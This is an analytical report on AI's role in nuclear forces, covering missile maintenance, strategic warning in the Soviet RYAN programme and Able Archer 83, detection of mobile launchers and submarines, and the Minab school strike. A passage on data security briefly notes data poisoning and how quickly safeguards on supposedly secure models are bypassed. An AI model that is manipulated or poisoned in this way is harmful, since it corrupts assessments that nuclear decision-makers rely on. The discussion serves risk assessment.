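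Insider threats are very rare. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to nuclear sites and two of them are dangerous. A tool that catches both and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce about 102 names, about 100 of them innocent people. The tool is more useful than that ratio suggests because investigators can review the list without the time pressure of a missile warning. But suspending all 102 people during the investigation could leave a base short of crews, and if investigators ignored the list because most of the flags are wrong, the tool would not help them find the two dangerous people.

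### One model across the whole fleet

A single model used on all 400 missiles could make the same mistake on every one, whereas different human inspectors make at least somewhat different mistakes.

Suppose that 40 of the 400 missiles contain the same type of failing capacitor. If different crews inspect them independently and each inspection has a 10 percent chance of missing the fault, about four bad missiles will stay in service. Now suppose that one model screens the whole fleet instead, with a 10 percent chance that it cannot recognise this fault at all. The expected number of bad missiles left in service is still four, but there is now a 10 percent chance that all 40 stay in service and a 90 percent chance that none do.

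Average accuracy would not reveal this difference. Running the model again wouldn't help either, just as extra reviewers add little when they all look at the same display. The best remedy is physical inspection that doesn't depend on the model's advice. If crews opened 30 missiles chosen at random, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one with the bad capacitor, assuming they recognised the fault when they saw it. Four test flights would have only about a 34 percent chance of including such a missile, so a few flights a year are a weak substitute for inspections.

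The slow pace of maintenance is a strong reason to consider AI low-risk there. Crews may have years to find a missed fault before anyone needs the missile, and no adversary sees the mistake in the meantime. Replacing a sound part by mistake is also easy to correct, although on the Minuteman III it could use up a scarce spare needed for a test flight.

These protections last only as long as the Air Force keeps funding them. Officials told GAO that it takes about six years to fully train a missile maintainer. If commanders reduced inspections because a model seemed reliable, then found that it wasn't, they could not quickly rebuild the workforce that used to check it.

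### A more valuable target for spies

Combining 60 data systems would help an adversary's spies as well as the Air Force's engineers. A record of one repair reveals little, but a full set might show which missiles are often out of service, which parts are running out and which supplier would be worth sabotaging. Starting with unclassified data reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. American secrecy rules address this problem by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts when it reveals more than the separate facts do.

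Sabotage could be worse than theft. Someone who changed the stored test results for a part could make a fault look like normal wear, and every assessment that used those results would be wrong. An AI agent gives attackers another system to target, because they might manipulate the model instead of the records. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought there was still a high risk of data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from. They also noted that hackers can get around the safeguards on supposedly secure models almost instantly.

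The present messy arrangement can also be insecure, since an unmanaged hard drive may have poor access controls and nobody may notice if its contents change. A central system could log every query, keep protected copies and compare records from different sources. The safest design would let the agent read the original records but not alter them, so that engineers could always check the originals. The public descriptions of the project emphasise searching, assessing and displaying data, which would fit such a design, but they don't make clear what access the agent would have.

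### When a repair estimate reaches a war plan

Maintenance predictions can also affect decisions beyond maintenance. AFLCMC lists "decision advantage during mission planning" as one benefit of condition-based maintenance, because commanders could predict the health of weapon systems and choose the most reliable ones. The statement concerns Air Force weapons in general. If commanders did the same with nuclear missiles, they would be using estimates meant for repair crews in war planning.

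Suppose planners want to destroy 100 targets and believe each missile has a 90 percent chance of working. If they assign two missiles to each target, about one target would survive (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). If the hidden capacitor fault has reduced the true figure to 80 percent, about four would survive (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), and more if missiles assigned to the same target tended to share the fault. In an attack on nuclear forces, the enemy could fire back from each surviving target.

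False confidence could therefore make a first strike look more attractive than it is. A wave of false alarms could also lead operators to take sound missiles off alert during a crisis, or convince leaders that their force was failing.

McDonnell and colleagues expect predictive maintenance to make nuclear missions less likely to fail, but they classify its overall effect on nuclear risk as uncertain. Accurate predictions would keep more missiles ready at any time, which could either strengthen deterrence or make leaders more willing to escalate. Their assessment is less reassuring than the workshop's, mainly because they consider how leaders might respond to a more capable force as well as whether the AI could cause an accident.

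Planners could avoid some of the danger by taking reliability figures from flight tests and physical inspections, and using the model's scores only to schedule repairs. That will be harder if the Air Force keeps flying fewer tests to save parts, because the model's estimates may then be the most recent figures available.

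## Can AI tell whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack?

Analysts can't check a forecast about a foreign government the way engineers can check a maintenance model's prediction, by opening the missile and looking. The forecast is about a decision that may exist only in a few people's heads, and those people may not have made it yet.

Analysts look for indicators, which are things an adversary would probably do before attacking. Mobile missile launchers might leave their bases, patterns of military radio traffic might change, or crews might start building shelters. All of these also happen in ordinary years, so strategic warning depends on comparing each sign with what is normal for that country and season, then judging what the signs mean together.

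AI can help a lot in noticing possible signs that an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack. It is much less clear that AI can help judge what those signs mean, and the best historical test, a Soviet programme of the 1980s, went badly.

### What AI adds at each step

Change-detection software lines up two satellite pictures of the same site, corrects for differences in angle and light, and marks what has changed. This lets a small team watch far more sites, though snow, shadows and camouflage can cause errors. Recognising a launcher in a picture is a separate and harder task.

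Other tools translate foreign text and sort it by topic or urgency. Mishra and Reiner list analysis and translation among the support jobs that narrow AI already does in nuclear command systems. But even a perfect translation can mislead if the speaker used the wrong word. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that participants in a 1983 NATO exercise repeatedly and mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes". Software that accurately transcribed and translated those conversations would have passed the mistake on to a nervous reader in Moscow.

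Software can also link reports that mention the same unit, person or place under different names. Agahi describes plans by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The danger is counting the same evidence twice, since two linked reports may come from one original source.

Forecasting is the most ambitious use. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes RAID, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that was intended to predict an opposing force's goals, movements and possibly emotions five hours ahead. On a battlefield, units move often and forecasters soon learn whether a prediction was right, but they can't practice this way on a government's decision to start a nuclear war.

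### When launchers leave their garrison

Suppose software correctly reports that a rival's mobile launchers have left their garrison during a crisis. The rival may be conducting an exercise, moving the launchers to safety because it fears an attack on the garrison, or preparing to strike.

Suppose analysts start by giving these explanations probabilities of 70, 28 and 2 percent. They then learn that warheads have left storage, which they would expect in 10 percent of exercises, 80 percent of precautionary moves and 95 percent of preparations to strike. Finally, they learn that the rival's leaders have moved to bunkers, for which the figures are 20, 70 and 90 percent. To update, they multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing the new sign if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100. (All these numbers are invented, and rounding affects the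 last row.)

| What analysts know | Exercise | Precaution | Preparation to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers have left | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Warheads have also left storage | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Leaders have also moved to bunkers | 7% | 83% | 9% |

Every detection in this example is correct, and together they nearly rule out an exercise. But the activity is still about nine times as likely to be a precaution as preparation for a strike, because a frightened government and an aggressive one do many of the same things. To tell them apart, analysts would need evidence of motive, such as what the leaders are telling each other, rather than sharper satellite images.

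The table also overstates the evidence by treating the two later signs as independent. A single alert order could cause both, in which case the second adds little. Even a 9 percent chance of nuclear attack might lead a government to put its own forces on alert. Its rival would then have more reason to take precautions, and analysts on both sides would see more warning signs.

A model trained mostly on peacetime examples could make this worse. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI that gives too much weight to routine changes in an adversary's force movements and passes its output to another AI that prepares strategic warnings for leaders. They also point out that the same act can mean different things in peace and war. A massive cyberattack might look like grounds for nuclear retaliation in peacetime, but in a war that has already killed thousands, choosing a cyberattack over a missile strike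 could be a step towards de-escalation.

### RYAN's computer model

The Soviet Union tried to automate strategic warning more than forty years ago. Its RYAN program, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", consisted of a computer model that scored the balance of power and a worldwide search by intelligence officers for signs of an imminent attack.

The fullest account of the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government partly declassified in 2015. By this account, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the country's top leadership body, that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly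 based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

The model turned all this into an index. It fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
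|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The index could fall without any hostile act. If Soviet power stayed the same and American power grew by a third, the score would drop from 60 to 45. Another 12.5 percent of American growth would lower it to 40. Because the model used economic data, a decade of strong American industrial growth could have looked like a growing threat of war.

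The score also measured only capability. KGB analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack if it had decisive superiority. If that assumption was wrong, accurate data could not have corrected it.

The board considered the model's influence on Politburo thinking unclear, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's scores. But it reports that if the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. It also includes a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would have attacked pre-emptively within a few weeks. The board's suspicion that Soviet leaders would trust a scientific-looking number, because almost all of them had trained as engineers, is plausible but speculative.

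East German files raise doubts about how well Soviet computing worked. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents records from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which joined the search for signs of attack. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, warned that, in Soviet experience, planned computer applications might never become working systems.

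### Reports that their authors doubted

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Strategic military intelligence became the KGB's top priority. In February 1983, Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for a nuclear attack, even if they had learned nothing new.

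According to the board, the list of things to watch included banks, slaughterhouses, post offices, and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks some indicators mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, for instance by slaughtering cattle in large numbers. By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, and it set aside 300 positions for the work. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree.

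Fischer found no sign that the two services had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, as the computer model did with its own data. He could not tell whether any number of positive signs would have meant that an attack was coming. He writes that the services relied on signs people could see from outside because they wanted agents who could report an American decision to attack, but didn't have them.

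Better access didn't always help. The KGB and the Stasi had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures. NATO had designed these procedures to give warning of a Soviet-bloc attack in time to mount a defence. The information did not reassure the two services, because they decided that the same procedures could also support an attack.

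Moscow's demand for reports made the evidence worse. Officers in the KGB's London station who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they had to report alarming signs anyway. One sent a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list of warning signs. In March 1984 headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The cables did not identify specific sources, which was usual in KGB reporting.

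The board describes a cycle in which leaders' worries produced more reports, which increased those worries. Software that linked these reports could have strengthened the cycle by treating similar warnings from several capitals as independent confirmation. The warnings were similar because the stations had all received similar instructions.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

Able Archer was NATO's annual rehearsal of its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, by the board's account. (Even the dates have caused arguments: Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter correcting the historian Gordon Barrass, who had the exercise starting on 2 November.)

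Unusually, that year's version tested new release procedures and practised moving NATO forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert. The wider series of exercises also included an airlift of American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The National Security Archive says there were 19,000 soldiers, while Jones, a nuclear specialist who has worked there, says 16,000.

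The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than usual. According to the board, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units. Almost all flights except intelligence missions stopped between 4 and 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert apparently ended on 11 November.

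The board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, but found it hard to tell how worried they were. American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. Rautenbach, however, calls the episode arguably one of the times the world came closest to nuclear use.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the alarmed account. Using archives from the former Soviet bloc, he argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it calmly. Soviet leaders' private remarks partly support him. Fischer quotes Andropov telling his East German counterpart in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo that the United States wouldn't dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

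These accounts conflict less if RYAN's parts are considered separately. KGB officers in London had their reporting orders by early 1983, and the computer model may have been running for years, but in October 1983 the indicators were still in seven binders. According to a Stasi report dated 7 November, a senior KGB officer told Wolf that no central decisions had yet been made on the wider system. Rautenbach wrongly places the 292-indicator catalogue in the run-up to Able Archer; it dates from a year later. There is good evidence of Soviet anxiety and a limited military alert, but much weaker evidence that RYAN caused either. None of these accounts shows that Soviet leaders decided to attack.

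American analysts made a different mistake. They detected unusual military activity but underestimated the fear that may have caused it. In official estimates in May and August 1984, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that their statements about one were propaganda. President Reagan had asked his ambassador in March whether Soviet leaders were truly afraid or only pretending to be. The National Security Archive concludes from the documents that both were true.

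### What language models do to doubtful reports

Militaries already use AI to analyse intelligence in conventional wars. Mishra and Reiner report that Israel and Ukraine have both done so. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and that this made targeting much faster. She cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

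Cases closer to nuclear weapons are mostly tests. Saltini and colleagues describe a classified project in which Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration examine how Anthropic's Claude model performs on nuclear matters and what risks it poses. The project isn't evidence that a language model writes strategic warnings.

To measure how often an AI tool's summaries are wrong, evaluators would have to compare them with the original reports and count the unsupported claims and missing caveats. Tests on public news stories are a rough guide at best, because intelligence reports are more fragmentary and their sources may be lying.

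Tests of AI summaries should count missing caveats separately, because a summary can lose them without adding anything false. For example, an analyst might report that a source with indirect access heard that some launcher crews might have received orders to leave their base, and that nobody has confirmed this. A language model asked for one clear sentence might write: "Launcher crews received orders to leave their base." That sentence omits "some", "might", the source's indirect access and the lack of confirmation. If the model combines ten such sentences into a briefing, readers may take all ten as established facts.

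The KGB's London officers did much the same by hand when they turned a newspaper story into a top-priority cable. A language model could do it to thousands of reports a day. One remedy is to make the software attach the original wording and source to every claim so that readers can check it.

US Strategic Command promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. That should cover intelligence summaries, but a person who reads only the summary can't see which doubts it left out.

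Wording can also mislead even when the analysis is sound. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks an AI whether there is "evidence to suggest that an enemy nuclear attack was likely". The AI takes "likely" to mean a probability above 50 percent and answers yes. The leader understands the word differently and concludes that the danger is greater than the AI estimated.

The question also has no time limit, so "likely" could refer to the next hour or the next year. It covers only evidence that points towards an attack, and in a crisis there will nearly always be some. The leader would learn more by asking for the probability of an attack within 48 hours, the strongest evidence against one, and other possible explanations for the same signs.

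### Why forecasts of an attack are hard to grade

Forecasters can measure overconfidence by checking their past predictions. If events that a model rated 90 percent likely happen only 60 percent of the time, the model is overconfident. This works for elections or ceasefires, which happen often enough to count, but it can't work directly for nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

Even a long record of forecasts might not help much in judging whether a forecaster gives useful warning. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If one attack occurs in 1,000 months, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero every month scores 0.00100. A second forecaster, who gives 5 percent in 20 tense months, including the month of the attack,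 and zero in the rest, scores 0.00095. The scores are almost the same, although only the second forecaster gave useful warning.

A good record on ordinary geopolitical questions wouldn't show that a model can warn of a nuclear attack. A better test would use frequent events involving nuclear forces, such as whether launchers will return to base within ten days or an exercise will end on schedule. Success would show that the model can predict an adversary's routines, but not how well it would perform when the adversary abandoned them.

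Participants in workshops held in 2020 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found it hard to believe that a nuclear-armed state would strike first based only on an algorithm's forecast of an attack. They expected leaders to wait for physical evidence, such as a detected launch. Rautenbach is less confident that leaders would wait, because they may lose patience in a crisis or come to trust machines far more than they do now. He also argues that waiting for a launch defeats the purpose of forecasting one.

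The workshop participants are probably right about a deliberate first strike. But leaders could take smaller steps, such as dispersing bombers or shortening launch times, on much weaker evidence, and those steps can still frighten an adversary.

### The case for using AI

The board found that signs of Soviet fear began appearing early in the 1980s, but American intelligence did not produce its first formal estimate on the subject until 1984. The FBI had noticed that Czechoslovak intelligence was trying much harder to learn whether an attack was coming, but this never reached the wider analysis. The national warning system's list of key indicators did not include information from double agents. A program that searched all these files for related reports might have revealed the pattern earlier.

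Many American officials also told the board that they had been unable to match their own forces' secret activities with Soviet moves that might be responses to them. Software could place both on one timeline. If a rival's launchers usually disperse two days after American bombers fly near its border, it becomes more plausible that the dispersal is a precaution rather than preparation for an attack. Governments might resist giving an analytic tool access to records of their own secret operations, but without those records the tool can't distinguish a rival's provocation from its response to something they did.

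Earlier warning also gives people more time to check it. With weeks of notice, they can question sources, telephone the other government or cancel an exercise. McDonnell and colleagues argue that AI could lower nuclear risk by giving leaders more time to decide.

The board's main recommendation suggests another role for AI. The board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation and weight it by its probability and by the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that in 1984 analysts had thought it 80 percent likely that Soviet fear was propaganda and 20 percent likely that it was real. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do ten times as much harm, the possibility that the fear was real would deserve more attention (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Software could keep track of every explanation, update each one as reports arrive, and flag evidence that doesn't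 fit the one analysts prefer. Software trained mostly on those analysts' own past assessments would be poor at challenging their views.

The method also needs a third weight, for the harm done by acting on a false explanation. Taking Soviet fear seriously mainly required Washington to hold exercises more carefully, which did little harm, while taking the possibility of an American attack seriously required Moscow to put nuclear forces on alert. A program in Moscow that counted only the harm of missing an attack would have recommended the alert almost every time.

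## How well can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

Software can detect that launchers have left their garrison much more easily than it can find them afterward. A garrison stays in one place, so analysts can photograph it every day, but a launcher on the road could be anywhere within a few hours' drive. AI can make the search far faster, but public tests give much less reason to trust it to identify the vehicle it has found, especially in unfamiliar terrain. There seem to be no public tests of AI against missile submarines.

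### Why silos are easier to find

A silo is a vertical concrete shaft built to hold a missile. Building one takes months of digging and leaves roads, fences and a heavy lid that satellites can photograph. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 200 Chinese silos under construction. Russia and the United States have given each other the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties. Image-recognition software can speed up the search for new sites, but it can't show whether a closed silo holds a missile.

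A road-mobile launcher is a large lorry that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. It has no concrete to protect it, so it survives by moving and hiding, perhaps in a tunnel, garage or forest. A missile submarine hides in seawater, which blocks radar and most light.

A correct sighting also goes out of date once the launcher moves. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. After two hours the circle covers about 20,000 square kilometres. The launcher has to stay on ground that can bear its weight, which rules out much of the circle, but the area still grows with the square of the time.

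### From an image to a track

Optical satellites take pictures that people can read easily, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, works at night and through cloud. It sends out radio pulses as it flies and combines the echoes into one detailed image. The image can be noisy and distorted, and according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a trained and experienced person can see the subtle differences between targets.

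A detector scans the image and marks places that might contain a launcher. A classifier then assigns each place to a class, such as "missile launcher" or "fuel lorry". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the task the same way. It adds that a useful system must cope with jamming and with vehicles and conditions that are new to it.

One picture is rarely enough to confirm a launcher, so operators check the place with a different kind of sensor. If that also detects the launcher, they try to keep it in view with drones or further satellite passes. They lose track of it when it goes under cover or when no drone or satellite is overhead. After that, they can only guess its location, and the guess gets less accurate by the minute.

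### Fifty launchers and a thousand mistakes

Suppose a country hides 50 launchers in 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. An optical detector that finds 90 percent of them and makes one false detection per 100 square kilometres, roughly the area of Paris, would produce 45 real detections and 1,000 false ones.

A radar satellite then checks every candidate. It keeps 90 percent of the real launchers and rejects 95 percent of the false detections. (All these figures are invented.)

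| Stage | Real launchers on the list | False detections on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical detector | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| After the radar check | About 40 | 50 | 45% |
| After one more independent check of the same quality | About 36 | 2 or 3 | 94% |

Each check makes the list more reliable but also removes some real launchers. Almost every entry on the final list would be correct, but a commander could not tell from it that 14 launchers were missing.

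If the radar satellite could examine one candidate a minute, it would need more than 17 hours to check all 1,045, and many of the launchers could have left by then. The arithmetic also assumes that the radar and the optical detector make unrelated mistakes. If they made many of the same mistakes and the radar rejected only half of the false detections, 500 would remain and only about 7 percent of the remaining candidates would be real.

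### The Missouri search

One false detection per 100 square kilometres may even be optimistic. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri used fewer than 100 Chinese examples to train neural networks to find the bases of missiles that shoot down aircraft. They then ran their best network over satellite images of about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China.

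The network processed about 19.6 million image tiles and flagged some 9,300. Software grouped neighbouring flags into about 2,100 candidate sites, or one per 42 square kilometres. Most of these must have been false, given how few Chinese sites the researchers had to learn from. Four novices with no experience of imagery analysis then reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, just over a second each. A conventional visual search of an equally large area took 81 times as long, or about 57 hours, and was about as accurate. Both searches had an F1 score of around 90 percent. (F1 combines the share of real sites that a search finds with the share of its reported sites that are real.)

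The novices could work so fast because these sites have a distinctive layout, typically four to six launch pads in a ring around a control position. The missile launchers are mobile, and Marcum and colleagues warn that they are often absent or out of sight, so a single image may not show whether a site is still active. Their network had mostly learned to recognise earthworks and roads, so its strong result on fixed sites is little evidence that AI can find a lone missile launcher under trees.

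### Recognising vehicles in new terrain

More than half of the research on recognising targets by radar still relies on MSTAR, the US military's 1990s collection of images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks score about 99 percent on it. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder test at China's National University of Defense Technology. They used an airborne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, from four angles above the horizon.

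They tried ten classification methods. When the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes and angles, the best method correctly identified 96.4 percent of the vehicles. When they trained the methods on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images from a city, a factory and woodland, accuracy ranged from 12.9 to 33.6 percent. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

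In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles to test what the networks were recognising. A network trained and tested on MSTAR images with the centre missing still identified the absent vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. On the Chinese dataset, the figure was 63.3 percent.

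In new scenes, this shortcut reduced accuracy. Shaya's network scored 22.8 percent on complete images and 30.8 percent when shown only the vehicle. Even without the background, it got more than two-thirds wrong, so the background explains only part of the failure.

Accuracy also depended on viewing angle, averaging 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4 percent if the network had seen no vehicle type from the test angle. If it had seen most types from that angle, it identified the few missing types correctly just 9 percent of the time and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle. A network could make the same mistake with a new missile launcher that foreign satellites have rarely imaged in the open.

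Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single researcher who mainly tested one network design, though its low scores in new scenes are in the same range as those of Liu and colleagues. Neither study of the newer dataset involved missile launchers. A launcher is far larger than a family car, which should make it easier to recognise. But the radar flew on an aircraft and could resolve details of 12 to 15 centimetres, and Liu and colleagues say that small targets such as vehicles are hard to classify in the coarser images from satellites. Every image in these tests also contained a vehicle, so the tests measured how well AI identifies vehicles, not how well it finds them. None of their percentages can therefore replace the 90 percent in the hypothetical search.

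One possible remedy is to show the model past images of identified vehicles alongside the new image. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves such images, which improved the results. This can only help if somebody has already photographed the launcher and labelled it correctly.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven's software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Nordot carried, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

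Identifying a tank in several kinds of imagery is a different task from spotting vehicles in drone video, so these figures don't show that Maven got worse. They also leave out how often the software reported tanks that weren't there. As a rough illustration, if the detector in the invented search found 60 percent of the launchers, 27 would remain after the radar check, compared with 13 or 14 if it found 30 percent.

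Newer official statements mostly concern speed and volume. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* and mentions millions of data labels, but gives no error rates. According to Breaking Defense (2025), NGA's director said that one targeting cell had cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise. He added that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, an average of one every 3.6 seconds per unit.

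Lieutenant General Bredenkamp told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The agency wants the software because no plausible number of extra analysts could look at all of that data.

### Decoys, camouflage and relocation

All the tests above involved vehicles that nobody had tried to hide. An adversary can cover its launchers, keep them under a roof or put out decoys. Camouflage causes false negatives, and decoys cause false positives that are harder to remove than ordinary mistakes because decoys are designed to pass inspection.

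Suppose the country in the invented search adds 50 decoys that both sensors flag as often as real launchers. The list after the radar check would then contain about 40 launchers, 40 decoys and 50 ordinary mistakes, and launchers would fall from 45 to 31 percent of the list. A cheap decoy may fool only one kind of sensor, since an object with the right shape may still reflect radar or give off heat differently from a launcher. This is a good reason to use several kinds of sensor, and McDonnell and colleagues list combining sensor data to tell decoys from real targets among the possible uses of AI.

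Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers during the 1991 Gulf War. A US Air Force survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any, rather than decoys, lorries and other similar-looking objects. Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, but an adversary can learn what the software looks for. A model that has learned where launchers usually go in peacetime could become useless if their crews received different orders in wartime.

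### Listening for submarines

Sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Underwater microphones called hydrophones pick up noise from a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller. Software separates the sound into frequencies and plots how they change over time. Rotating machinery leaves steady lines on the plot, and a classifier can learn which patterns come from a trawler, a tanker or a submarine.

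A classifier can monitor many hydrophones at once and may recognise a pattern too faint for a human listener. It can't recover a sound that never reached the hydrophone. In the simplest model, sound spreads out over a growing sphere:

*received power ∝ emitted power ÷ distance²*

If a detection system must receive a certain minimum sound power to recognise a submarine, the area one hydrophone covers is proportional to the sound power the submarine emits. If the submarine emits a tenth as much, the area shrinks to a tenth. Better software can lower the minimum. Halving it would double the area, but engineers could cancel the gain by halving the sound power the submarine emits.

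Sound travels less predictably in the real ocean than the formula assumes. Differences in temperature, salinity and pressure bend sound, so it barely reaches some zones and travels very far through others. Ships, wind, rain and animals add noise that changes by the hour. A model trained on recordings from one sea could do badly in another, as the radar networks did in new terrain. Training data are also scarce, because navies keep recordings of submarines secret and the quietest submarines produce the fewest usable recordings.

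Searchers can find even a silent submarine by sending out a pulse of sound and listening for an echo. But the seabed and the surface return echoes too, and the pulse gives away the searcher's position. Other traces, such as a submarine's slight effect on the Earth's magnetic field, fade over short distances.

Navies don't publish their submarine detection rates, so no public measurements support the claim that AI will soon make the oceans transparent or the claim that it never will.

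### What the three largest nuclear powers are doing

The grades McDonnell and colleagues gave in 2022 show interest in using AI to find both mobile missiles and submarines. On their scale, "pursuing" is a step beyond "exploring".

| Task | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile missiles | Almost certainly pursuing image recognition and data fusion; likely exploring AI-enabled drones and the study of launchers' habits | Likely pursuing AI to find both fixed and mobile targets | Almost certainly exploring AI to find mobile targets |
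| Finding submarines | Likely exploring machine learning for acoustic signals | Likely implemented AI of an unknown type in aircraft sensors | Very likely pursuing data fusion with older AI |

Many of these judgements rest on work in related fields. The American grade for image recognition is based on the view that searching for missile launchers is a natural extension of Project Maven. The American grade for submarine acoustics draws on Cold War signal processing, and according to a footnote, it is unclear whether the US Navy is still tasked with hunting an adversary's missile submarines. China's grade for mobile targets relies on research that could be useful for targeting, done at a university of its missile force. The evidence for Russia's submarine grade includes an announcement by a company that makes the sensors.

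The evidence for China's submarine-hunting is more direct because it includes research funded by the Chinese navy on combining data from sensors and uncrewed vessels.

### The school in Minab

Target identification requires keeping the record of a target correct as well as finding it. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarising a Bloomberg report, puts the toll at 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

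The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account comes from officials who described it to reporters. They agree that the main fault in the data was that the American targeting database still listed the school as military. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times. By 2018, images showed a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

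An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting the entry. As early as March 2026, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike. The newspaper reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

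The role of AI is less clear. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. Palantir built the system, which displays intelligence from many sources in one place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a figure of 179 sources at US Central Command in 2024 and describes how people can confirm the labels AI puts on objects.

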